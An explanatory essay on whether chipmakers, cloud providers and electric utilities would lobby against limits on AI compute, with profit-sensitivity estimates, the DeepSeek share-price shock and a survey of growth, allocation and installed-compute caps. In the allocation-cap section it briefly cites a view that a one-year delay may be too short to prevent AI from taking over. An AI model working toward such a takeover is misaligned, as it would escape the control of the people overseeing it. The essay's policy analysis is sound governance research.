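# Chipmakers, cloud providers and electric utilities as interest groups against limits on AI compute

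## Who sells AI computing, and the argument that they would oppose limits

Building and running artificial intelligence takes an enormous amount of computation, known as compute and measured in arithmetic operations or hours of chip time. Some of the best-known AI companies own very little of the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, rent theirs from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, as the research organisation Epoch AI notes in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The cloud providers buy chips from designers, the designers pay factories to make them, and power companies supply the electricity.

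Some people who worry about the speed of AI development want governments to limit compute. One proposal is a growth cap, which would let the compute used for frontier training (training the most capable models) grow by no more than a set factor each year. Chipmakers, cloud providers and electric utilities have an obvious reason to dislike such a rule, because their revenue depends on how much they sell and much less on which AI company wins. It is less clear whether this reasoning is correct on closer examination, and whether it would lead to effective political opposition.

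### One rack of chips, from design to power bill

It is easiest to see who earns what by following a single piece of equipment. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a cabinet, or rack, that holds 72 AI chips, and in late 2025 it was the usual building block of a new AI data centre.

Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips. By the end of 2025, its products supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). AMD sells competing chips, and Broadcom helps large data-centre operators, including Google, design their own.

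Almost all of these designs go to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). TSMC also does about 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one working unit, according to Akimitsu's study of market concentration at each stage of AI production (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of the fast memory that AI chips need. This memory is the most expensive component of the chip, and in late 2025 it was perhaps the tightest bottleneck in the supply chain. In December 2026, ABC News still reported that manufacturing, packaging and memory were struggling to keep up with demand (*What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*).

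Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro assemble the NVL72 rack, which cloud providers buy. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), works out the finances of one rack. It costs a cloud provider about $3 million, plus another $1.5 million for land, building, electrical systems, cooling and other items. In October 2025, three cloud providers advertised the rack for rent at between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. Running it costs about $190,000 a year, including $105,000 for electricity.

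Divided by 72 chips and the hours in a year, the cheapest of those offers comes to $10.50 per chip-hour. The electricity for that hour costs about 17 cents. At those prices, a fully rented rack would repay its $4.5 million in well under a year. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate about one year, with a wide margin of error, because large customers negotiate discounts, some chips sit idle or break, and the provider has overheads that this calculation omits.

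Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 63% of the cloud market, though much of that is ordinary web hosting and storage. Oracle and CoreWeave are smaller rivals.

At 17 cents, power is a minor cost, but data centres need a great deal of it. A single rack draws over 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and the largest sites need a gigawatt or more. Operators connect to the grid, build gas turbines on site, or do both. A typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for its own grid connection, so access to electricity increasingly determines who can build. Their demand also makes data centres unusually important customers for electricity sellers. They used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and Akimitsu cites projections of 6.7% to 12% by 2028. Some of the sellers are regulated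 utilities, which earn a regulator-set return on their invested capital. Others are merchant generators, which sell at market prices.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are at the end of this supply chain and pay for a growing share of it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

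Some companies hold more than one position in this chain. Google designs chips, rents out data centres and trains its own frontier models. SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI, has agreed to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Companies like these gain both from selling more compute and from having the best model, and a limit on compute could bring these two interests into conflict.

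### What developers do with the computing

Training adjusts a model using vast quantities of data until it performs well. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that training a recent frontier model takes around 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Inference is running the finished model for users. One chatbot answer takes something like 100 trillion calculations, a trillionth of what the training took, but the total is large because ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, who return repeatedly.

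Popular accounts tend to miss a third use of compute, which comes before a developer commits to the final training run: experiments, generating artificial data, and models that are never released. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' total research and development spending on compute with the cost of the final runs behind their released models. They estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but the final run was a minority of the spending at all three companies, which differ enormously in size.

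Inference now also uses a large share of compute. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development (including final training runs) and inference. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development and $2.7 billion on inference that year.

The compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Developers keep adding compute because models trained with more of it have consistently performed better. They get it by using more chips at once, training for longer, and buying better chips. Chips improve quickly, but by much less than fivefold a year, so the cost of training has also grown, by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

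Epoch AI considers GPT-5 an exception to OpenAI's pattern of increasing training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation. Growth from longer training runs may also end soon. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, the length beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense. Developers could respond by using even more chips, which would benefit the companies that sell them.

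Against that background, a cap on growth could be very restrictive. An early proposal, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023), suggested holding growth in the size of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude, or 58%, a year. That would permit a tenfold increase over five years, compared with 3,000-fold on the recent trend. The effect also depends on the starting point. Nardo counted from 10^24 operations in 2022, so a run of 10^26, about the size of recent ones, would not be allowed until 2032. The same 58% cap would be far milder if it started from today's largest runs.

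### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting the suppliers to fight such a rule goes like this:

1. The profits of chipmakers, cloud providers and power companies depend on how much AI compute the world buys, rents and powers.
2. A growth cap would reduce that amount.
3. Higher prices would not make up for the lost sales.
4. The firms act politically on this interest, and their action changes what governments do.

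The argument needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give all four together a 41% chance. Different premises may also fail for different industries, so the argument might hold for chipmakers, for example, but not for utilities. Even where it fails, firms might oppose a cap for other reasons, such as expecting a mild rule to lead to a harsh one.

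The argument's most plausible premise is that these companies depend on sales volume, at least those that sell little besides AI hardware. Carpinelli and colleagues expect profits to shrink fastest at companies that focus almost exclusively on AI chips if demand disappoints, while conglomerates can rely on other income. The big cloud providers probably still get most of their revenue from conventional services. A frontier developer, by contrast, could keep its lead while spending less on training if a cap held back its rivals equally.

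The claim that a growth cap would reduce volume is much weaker than it looks, because final training runs use little of the world's AI compute. The five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half of that compute at the end of 2025, according to the tentative estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If they had exactly half, all five split it evenly between research and inference as OpenAI did, and final runs took between 10% and 23% of the research half, then final runs used roughly 2% to 6% of the world's AI compute. This estimate is crude because it mixes spending with capacity, but the order of magnitude is probably right. A cap on final runs alone would therefore affect a small share of the market, while one that also counted experiments would affect perhaps a quarter.

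The chips would not necessarily go unsold, either. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed ways of pacing AI (deliberately delaying the date at which AI of a given capability arrives) that don't limit a company's total compute. *How to pace the US frontier* describes one option that would require developers to spend at least, say, 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. Nvidia could sell just as many chips under that rule. A growth cap might have the same result in practice if developers moved the freed capacity to paying users. Axios reported in *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. While demand exceeds supply, the availability of memory, packaging and power limits chip sales, so if one buyer drops out, another will take its place.

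But the queue reflects demand this year, while a growth cap would apply over many years. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling each year while final training runs kept growing fivefold, those runs' share of the stock would rise from 4% to more than 30% in four years. Neither trend is likely to last that long, but the direction matters because a cap would mostly take future business from suppliers. Suppliers would also lose business indirectly, and that loss may well be larger. More capable models attract more customers, as Ostrovsky points out, so slower training would probably slow the growth of inference too. Nobody has measured how large that effect is.

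A rule that makes something scarce also lets whoever holds it charge more, and economists call the extra profit a scarcity rent. A chipmaker that sold 20% fewer chips would need a 25% higher price to keep its revenue, and somewhat less than that to keep its profit, since it would have fewer chips to pay for. Tight supply raised the price of a chip-hour by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and for cloud providers nearly all of that increase is extra profit on racks already in place.

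The effect on prices, though, depends on whether the rule restricts supply or demand. A ceiling on the number of chips that anyone may install leaves demand unchanged and pushes prices up. A growth cap on training reduces demand from some buyers, so prices would, if anything, fall. The premise that higher prices would not compensate sellers for lost sales therefore looks fairly safe for a growth cap but doubtful for a limit on supply. Regulated utilities differ because they cannot simply raise their prices when power is short.

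An interest in opposing limits doesn't mean that a supplier will act on it or succeed. Akimitsu draws on the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that a firm that dominates its market has more money to spend on politics and more reason to spend it. If he is right, suppliers should differ in their political spending, because they differ in market power. On the index that American competition authorities use to measure market concentration, 10,000 is a monopoly and anything above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 and cloud computing 1,410. But the index is not enough to show which suppliers have the most influence in Washington, because TSMC, the dominant packaging firm, is a foreign company, while the leading cloud companies are among the largest in the United States.

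Firms with a clear stake may also keep quiet, either because they leave the arguing to the frontier developers or because they need something else from the same government, such as an export licence or a permit for a power line. Firms that do lobby hard can still fail to stop the limits.

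## How far each firm's profit depends on compute volume

All of these companies earn something from AI computing, so it is not very informative to say that they depend on its volume without measuring how much. A 10% drop in the world's AI compute would severely hurt Nvidia's annual profit but barely affect Amazon's.

### Measuring volume dependence

A firm's volume dependence is the percentage change in its profit when total AI compute changes by 1%, with prices held constant. A 1% fall in compute would reduce profit by 1% at a firm with a volume dependence of 1, and by 0.1% at a firm with a volume dependence of 0.1.

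Dependence on having the best model, by contrast, is how much a firm's profit changes when the lead passes from one developer to another and total compute stays the same. If OpenAI lost customers to Anthropic, OpenAI's investors would suffer, but TSMC would probably make about as many chips as before.

Three figures give a rough score for volume:

volume dependence = (AI's share of revenue) × (profit lost per dollar of lost sales) ÷ (operating profit per dollar of revenue)

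The middle term depends on how much spending a firm can avoid when sales drop. A chip designer that sells fewer chips can order fewer parts, so it loses only its margin on the lost sales. A factory owner has already paid for the factory, so its profit falls by nearly the full amount of the lost sales.

Chip sellers need one further adjustment. Cloud providers rent out the chips that exist, and power companies run them, so their business follows the total stock. A chipmaker sells only the additions to that stock, which roughly tripled in 2025. Call it 100 units at the start of the year and 300 at the end, which makes sales of 200. If the stock had ended the year 1% lower, at 297, sales would have been 197, a drop of 1.5%. Now suppose the stock grows by only 20% in a year, from 100 to 120. Ending 1% lower then means selling 18.8 units instead of 20, a drop of 6%. (Sales of replacements for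 old chips would soften this.)

Chipmakers' profits depend on the stock of compute growing, and each percentage point of lost growth hurts them more as growth slows. A cloud provider could still earn good profits from a stock that had stopped growing, at least until its chips became obsolete.

### Chipmakers

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion (93%) came from data centres. Operating income was $77.5 billion. The gross margin was 74.8%, so production costs were about a quarter of revenue. At that margin, a 1% drop in data-centre sales would have reduced revenue by $1.08 billion and production costs by about $0.27 billion, lowering operating income by $0.81 billion, or 1.04%. Adjusted for the stock at 2025's growth rate, Nvidia's score is about 1.6.

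That saving assumes Nvidia can stop buying parts, but it has already committed to large purchases. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion during the quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That is more than three years of production costs at the quarter's pace, or closer to two years if revenue grows by about 75% in the year to January 2028, the outlook reported in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). If Nvidia had to pay for parts it couldn't use, each dollar of lost sales would cut profit by a dollar, and the score would rise from 1.04 to 1.39 before the stock adjustment. Suppliers would probably agree to defer some orders, so the true score should fall between those two figures.

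Nvidia's profit is extremely sensitive to the number of chips it ships, but for now it would change little if any one customer wanted fewer, because supply limits sales. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in August 2026 that demand was growing much faster than the 70% he was forecasting, and that 70% was what supply allowed (Fortune, 2026). While that remains true, a modest loss of demand shortens the queue for chips without reducing sales.

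Nvidia's buyers have become more varied. In the October quarter, companies with the very largest data centres, which Nvidia calls hyperscale customers, bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products, or 56% of the total. A year earlier their share was 69%, based on figures in Nvidia's *Q227 Revenue by Market Platform Slides*. Sales to everyone else (smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises) nearly tripled over the same year.

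Nvidia looks more dependent on a few buyers when its revenue is broken down by direct customer, but those shares are weak evidence of who decides how many chips to buy. Three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue in the six months to July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that two customers made up 39% of revenue in a single quarter in the middle of 2025. A direct customer is whoever buys from Nvidia first, and Nvidia's *Segment Information* includes distributors and equipment manufacturers. Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-centre revenue it received from companies based in Taiwan in its 2026 fiscal year was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The customer behind the 16% share may therefore be a firm that assembles servers for several cloud providers.

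Nvidia doesn't report revenue from training and inference separately, as Blackwood (2026) points out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*. An outsider therefore can't work out from its accounts how much of its revenue a limit on training would affect.

Nvidia sells to so many kinds of customer that it has little reason to care which lab has the best model, unless that lab is Google. On Nvidia's August 2026 earnings call, its finance chief, Colette Kress, listed AI labs as one of several sources of growth, along with large clouds, other businesses and governments. Google trains its models on chips of its own design, so if it took customers from developers that rent Nvidia hardware, Nvidia's sales could fall even if total compute stayed the same.

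TSMC is better protected against that, since it manufactures chips for Nvidia and for most of Nvidia's competitors. It is also less dependent on AI. TSMC's management put AI accelerators at just under a fifth of revenue for 2025. The company doesn't report AI as a separate business, and its nearest category, high-performance computing, also includes processors for ordinary servers and PCs. That category was 57% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025. Total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.72 billion, 41% more than a year earlier (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the record profit to demand for AI.

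TSMC expected an operating margin of 56.5% to 58.5% for the last quarter of 2026, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of its October earnings call. If nearly all of TSMC's costs are fixed in the short run, its score is about 0.3 when only accelerators count as AI and about 1 when all high-performance computing does. The lower figure is now too low because AI has grown since 2025. However, Apple and other phone companies might take over some of the capacity that AI customers gave up, which would lower the score.

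TSMC's exposure comes more from what it is building. 张 reports capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026, more than a full quarter's revenue, and nearly 25 construction projects under way around the world. A chip factory takes years to build and pays off only if customers use its capacity. TSMC's return on this spending therefore depends on the compute market of 2028 and later, which a growth cap adopted now would affect most.

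AI orders also raise memory makers' profits on their other products. A given amount of AI memory uses about three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory, so AI orders leave less for phones and PCs and push up the price of everything the memory companies sell. SK Hynix kept 58% of its revenue as operating profit in the last quarter of 2025, up from 41% a year earlier. In 2023, when there was a glut of memory, it lost 7.7 trillion won, or roughly $6 billion. A score calculated at constant prices leaves out most of this price effect, so it probably understates how much SK Hynix would suffer from a fall in AI volume, which would also lower the price of its other products.

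### Cloud providers

At the prices Carpinelli and colleagues collected, the owner of a rack of chips loses $6.6 million a year in rent if the tenant leaves, and avoids at most $190,000 in running costs. About 97 cents of each lost dollar of rent therefore comes out of profit. The effect on the whole company depends on how much else it sells and how much it has borrowed.

CoreWeave sells little besides compute and has borrowed heavily. In the third quarter of 2025 it had revenue of $1.36 billion, an operating profit of $52 million and interest costs of $311 million, so it made a loss overall. If revenue had been 1% lower and costs had stayed the same, its operating profit would have fallen by about 26%, which gives it a score of 26. The score is this high mostly because the profit was close to zero. Still, CoreWeave needs volume to pay its lenders, which is more urgent than meeting shareholders'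 hopes for growth.

Contracts protect CoreWeave for a while. By September 2025 its customers had committed to $55.6 billion of future payments, about ten times its annual revenue at that quarter's pace. Most of these contracts require the customer to pay whether or not it uses the chips. If a limit reduced the use of compute, CoreWeave would still receive those payments as long as its customers stayed solvent and the courts didn't accept the new law as an excuse for not paying.

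Oracle has taken a similar position on a larger scale, with an established software business behind it. In November 2025 its contracted backlog was $523 billion and its debt was above $100 billion. According to press reports, about $300 billion of the backlog came from a single agreement with OpenAI. Oracle therefore has a stake in who leads in AI as well as in how much compute it sells. If OpenAI fell badly behind, it might be unable to pay, and Oracle would have to find other customers at market prices.

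At the three largest cloud companies, AI is a smaller part of a much bigger business. Amazon's cloud division earned $45.6 billion of the company's $80 billion operating profit in 2025. Google Cloud earned $5.3 billion in the last quarter of that year, about 15% of operating profit at Alphabet, Google's parent. Those figures cover all cloud services, and none of the three companies publishes its profit from AI alone. If AI brought in a quarter of each cloud division's profit, which is only a guess, Amazon's score would be about 0.14 and Alphabet's about 0.04.

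The big cloud providers' scores are probably rising. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill, much of which goes to them, is now close to $10 billion, which shows how quickly one customer can grow. The providers have also bought so much hardware that a fall in use would leave them with large depreciation charges and less income to cover them. Even so, Amazon and Google still depend far less on AI volume than Nvidia does.

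### Firms with interests on both sides

Microsoft both rents computing to OpenAI and owns part of it, with a stake of about 27% after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. If a rule led OpenAI to rent $1 billion less computing from Microsoft for training, and the racks stood idle, Microsoft would lose about $970 million. OpenAI would save $1 billion, and Microsoft's share of that saving would be about $270 million. Microsoft would be about $700 million worse off, because it would lose far more as OpenAI's supplier than it would gain as a shareholder.

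But if another customer rents the racks at the same price, Microsoft loses no rent, keeps its $270 million and so gains when OpenAI trains less. This second case is more realistic when compute is scarce, at least for a modest cut. The calculation leaves out the effect of slower training on OpenAI's value. If investors expected OpenAI to earn much less in future, Microsoft could lose more on its shares than it saved. But if the rule held back all of OpenAI's competitors equally, the value might hardly change.

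The same reasoning applies to Amazon's stake in Anthropic, although that stake is a different size. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic, equal to more than half its operating profit for the quarter. The gain came from Anthropic's success, and no one could have predicted it from the total amount of compute in the world.

Google has the most mixed interests. It owns part of Anthropic, rents computing to it and agreed in October 2025 to give it access to as many as a million Google-designed chips. It also competes with Anthropic through its own Gemini models. A limit on frontier training would cost Google some cloud revenue, save it some of its own training costs, and protect or threaten its search business depending on where competitors stood when the limit took effect. Nobody outside the company could confidently estimate the net effect,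 and Google's own divisions would probably disagree about it.

By the summer of 2026, Nvidia held $101 billion of equity in the AI start-ups and smaller clouds that buy its chips, according to the venture investor Tunguz. It was also giving customers longer to pay. The average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in a quarter, and customers owed it $63 billion. Nvidia also provided guarantees for power and leases. The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* suggests it did so because its sales had come to depend on a handful of buyers, some of whom might later cut back.

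Such holdings could in principle give Nvidia a reason to care who wins, and they are large enough to affect its results. From February to April 2026, Nvidia had operating income of $53.5 billion and net income of $58.3 billion. Net income was higher even though it is measured after tax, so Nvidia must have made well over $5 billion outside its ordinary business, presumably largely from its investments.

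Nvidia's profit still depends far more on selling chips than on its investments. A 10% fall in the value of the portfolio would cost it about $10 billion once, while a 10% fall in data-centre sales would cost about $32 billion in operating profit every year, at the October quarter's rate. The two falls would tend to happen together, because a small cloud company that can't rent out its chips loses value, may not pay its debts and stops buying more chips. Nvidia's investments therefore make it more dependent on compute volume than its sales alone would.

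Meta, by contrast, buys enormous amounts of compute and uses most of it itself, for example to choose which posts and advertisements people see and to train its own models. Nearly all of its revenue comes from advertising. Compute is an expense for Meta, so a rule that reduced other companies' demand and made chips cheaper would help it. Meta would object to a rule that restricted its own training, but for the same reason as other AI developers, which is fear of falling behind.

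### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a reasoning model called R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models, and DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of the model underneath it cost only about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. A week later, on Monday 27 January, investors seem to have suddenly concluded that AI might need much less hardware than they had thought.

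| Company | Main interest in AI compute | Share price, 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra | Sells electricity | −28% |
| Constellation | Sells electricity | −21% |
| Nvidia | Designs chips | −17% |
| Broadcom | Designs chips | −17% |
| Oracle | Rents out computing | −14% |
| TSMC (US-listed shares) | Manufactures chips | −13% |
| Alphabet | Rents out computing, trains models | −4% |
| Microsoft | Rents out computing, part-owner of OpenAI | −2% |
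| Amazon | Rents out computing, part-owner of Anthropic | about 0% |
| Meta | Buys compute for itself | +2% |

Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value in one day, the largest such loss by any company at the time. The order of the share price changes matches the scores fairly well. Companies that mainly sell hardware fell by more than a tenth, the diversified clouds fell slightly or not at all, and the one company that mainly buys compute gained.

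The power companies are the odd ones out. Data centres still used only a small share of American electricity, so AI can't have accounted for much of what Vistra earned in January 2025. Vistra hadn't even announced a major data-centre contract for its nuclear plants. But its shares had more than tripled during 2024 because investors expected AI to make electricity scarce and expensive, and it was this expectation that collapsed. A share price reflects profits for decades to come, while the volume scores describe profits now. For electricity sellers at market prices, the two are far apart. (Regulated utilities raise different issues.)

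Volume did not drop as feared. Nvidia's shares rose by about 9% the next day and reached new records by the summer, and both power companies had regained their losses by the autumn. Over the following weeks, the big cloud companies confirmed or raised their spending plans. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $35.6 billion in the quarter that was just ending when the shock hit, rose in every quarter after that, and had tripled by October 2026.

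One explanation is the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Similarly, if AI becomes cheaper to run, people may use so much more of it that total compute rises. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, invoked the paradox within hours of the sell-off. The later sales figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, since demand was growing for many other reasons.

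A single day's share price changes are decent evidence of how the companies rank by exposure. All of them received the same news on the same morning, and investors with money at stake put them in much the same order as a ranking based on their accounts would.

Share prices are much weaker evidence of its size. If Nvidia's share price moved in proportion to its profit, a 17% fall would mean investors expected compute to be between 11% and 16% lower, depending on whether the stock adjustment applies. Nobody knows what they actually expected. Shares that had risen the most also had the most room to fall, and DeepSeek's results had been public for a week, so some of the selling must have been a reaction to other people's selling.

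Apart from its implications for compute volume, the news suggested that a Chinese company had nearly caught up with the leading American developers, which is bad for anyone who owns a stake in them. Microsoft's 2% fall could reflect its stake in OpenAI as easily as its data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price at the time, so a developer's loss cannot be compared directly with a supplier's.

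A growth cap would be a different kind of shock from DeepSeek, which appeared to show that developers needed less compute to get the same result. Under a cap, developers would want as much compute as before and could still use the chips to serve customers.

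## Which kinds of limit reduce the volume of computing sold

Some government limits on AI compute would leave suppliers' total sales unchanged, because they would affect only who gets the chips or what developers do with them. The table sorts the main kinds of limit by whether the total volume of computing sold would have to fall if everyone obeyed the rule.

| Kind of limit | What it restricts | Must total volume fall? |
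|---|---|---|
| Destination cap | How many chips may go to certain countries | Only if nobody elsewhere wants them |
| Priority for domestic buyers | The order in which sellers fill orders | No |
| Training-compute threshold | How developers handle models above a certain size | No |
| Growth cap | How fast compute for frontier training may grow | Only if nobody else wants the chips |
| Allocation cap | The share of a developer's compute spent on making models more capable | Only if customers don't want the rest |
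| Cap on installed compute | How much computing power may be in use | Yes, if the cap is below the trend |
| Ban on new data centres | Construction in the area that the ban covers | Yes, if builders can't go elsewhere |

Several of these answers depend on whether buyers are waiting for chips. The AI diffusion rule, which the American government issued in January 2025 and later withdrew, capped chip exports to most countries. While Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, it can sell a chip barred from one country to a buyer in another, so its total sales don't fall. They would start to fall once supply caught up with demand, because the remaining buyers would already have all the chips they wanted.

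A rule that gives domestic buyers priority changes who gets chips first during a shortage. It should leave total world sales about the same, because factory capacity limits sales during a shortage and the rule has no effect at other times. An American seller could still lose foreign customers who get tired of waiting and buy from a competitor.

When existing AI laws mention compute, they most often use it as a threshold. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Thresholds are useful because, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains, training compute roughly tracks how well a model performs and how risky it is. A developer that crosses the threshold has to do more testing and paperwork, but it can still train as large a model as it likes.

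A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and two with more than 10^26. Epoch AI extrapolates to around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A law that prohibited runs above a fixed threshold would be a growth cap set at zero, since the size of the largest permitted run would not increase.

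### Growth caps

Under a growth cap, if the largest run allowed today is C and the limit grows by a factor of g each year, the largest run allowed in n years is C × g^n. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* sets g at 1.58, as the researcher Jaime Sevilla had suggested. The proposal is modeled on the 2°C target in climate policy, which governments and companies could coordinate around before they agreed on how to enforce it.

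Several commenters on that proposal worried about what they called an overhang. Chips would keep getting better and more numerous while training runs grew slowly, so anyone who broke the rule could make a large, sudden jump. One commenter therefore wanted the cap to be slightly looser than Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. An overhang can build up only if somebody keeps buying chips, so people who fear one are assuming that a growth cap would leave much of the suppliers' business intact.

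More recent proposals cover research as well as training runs. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof proposes a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for research and development each year, with a progressive tax on companies that approach it. A separate cap on individual training runs would serve as a backstop, since a large run is harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments. Companies could earn a higher research cap by convincing regulators that they can manage the added risk.

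Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives another reason for a limit to cover research. If a rule delayed only training runs, developers would keep finding better methods and save them up. Progress could then come in a burst when regulators approved the next run, and a rival might steal the methods in the meantime.

### Allocation caps

An allocation cap limits the share of a developer's compute that goes to making models more capable, but not its total compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) sets out a detailed version, using the example of a hypothetical developer that has to cut this share from about two thirds to 20%.

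| Use of the developer's compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The developer uses 93% of its chips in both cases, so its cloud provider would collect the same rent and the power company would sell roughly the same amount of electricity.

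The 51% comes from scaling up each permitted use by a factor of about 2.7 to take up the compute that capabilities research no longer uses, not from a forecast of what customers would buy. If the developer's total compute also tripled in the year the rule took effect, it would need to serve customers with about eight times as much compute as before (3 × 51 ÷ 19). The most successful developers might find enough demand, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025. A less popular developer might have to cut its prices or leave chips idle.

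Such a rule could even increase demand for chips. At a 20% limit, a developer needs five chips for every one it uses for capabilities research, compared with about one and a half when the share is 66%. If the other four chips earned enough from customers to cover their cost, a developer that wanted to do more research would have a reason to buy more chips. In the tripling example, growth in total compute would almost cancel the cut, because capabilities researchers would end the year with 20% of 3 units, or 0.6, compared with 0.66 a year earlier.

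This may be one reason the proposal is modest in its aims. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the AI Futures Project blog post that introduced it, roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. (An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress that begins when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI.) Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

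An allocation cap works only if somebody can check what the chips are doing. Dean and Larsen's answer is a system of verified compute allocation disclosures, which has four steps:

1. The developer logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which type of chip, for how many hours and with what data.
2. AI classifiers and human staff sort the jobs into capabilities and other work, and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit.
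3. The developer publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capabilities research.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

The sorting step is probably the hardest. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it makes models any more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and they admit that many cases are unclear. They also say the basic method would fail against a developer seriously trying to cheat. With further measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. At first, developers could publish the figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires. Later, the figures should go somewhere with more serious penalties for lying, such as financial reports.

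Lifland argues that nearly every restriction on AI research needs a system like this, because a developer could otherwise do the prohibited work on unmonitored chips. Suppliers could help find those chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests requiring the leading chip producers to hand over detailed production and sales records, which inspectors would compare with the compute that developers declare. Nvidia might dislike the paperwork and the loss of confidentiality, but neither would directly reduce its sales.

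Even a complete pause in making models more capable could leave the chips running. The AI Futures Project says one way to enforce a temporary pause is to make developers spend all their compute on inference. Suppliers would lose no sales at first, though a long pause might eventually reduce demand.

Other proposals to slow AI don't restrict compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (better models have lower perplexity). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but warns that developers could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Under a perplexity limit, developers could use as many chips as they wanted, provided that their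 models' perplexity didn't fall below the permitted minimum.

### A cap on all compute

A strict enough cap on all installed compute reduces the volume of computing sold. Chipmakers would lose sales before cloud providers, because chipmakers sell only the additions to the installed stock.

Suppose the world's stock of AI compute is K at the start of the year and grows by a factor G, so that it ends the year at GK. During the year, a fraction d of the original stock wears out or becomes too old to be worth running. Buyers have to replace those chips as well as add new ones, so

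purchases = GK − K + dK = (G − 1 + d)K

Suppose d is 0.2 and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before. If the stock triples, purchases are 2.2K. If a cap holds G to 1.5, purchases are 0.7K, or 68% lower, even though the stock still grows by half.

The change in chip revenue depends on purchases and prices in both this year and the year before. If the stock also tripled the year before, it grew from K/3 to K, and purchases were 2.2 × K/3, or about 0.73K. If a unit of compute cost $1 last year, it costs $1/1.4, or about 71 cents, this year. Without a cap, chip revenue rises from 0.73K to 1.57K dollars, an increase of 114%. With the cap, it falls to 0.5K dollars, a decrease of 32%.

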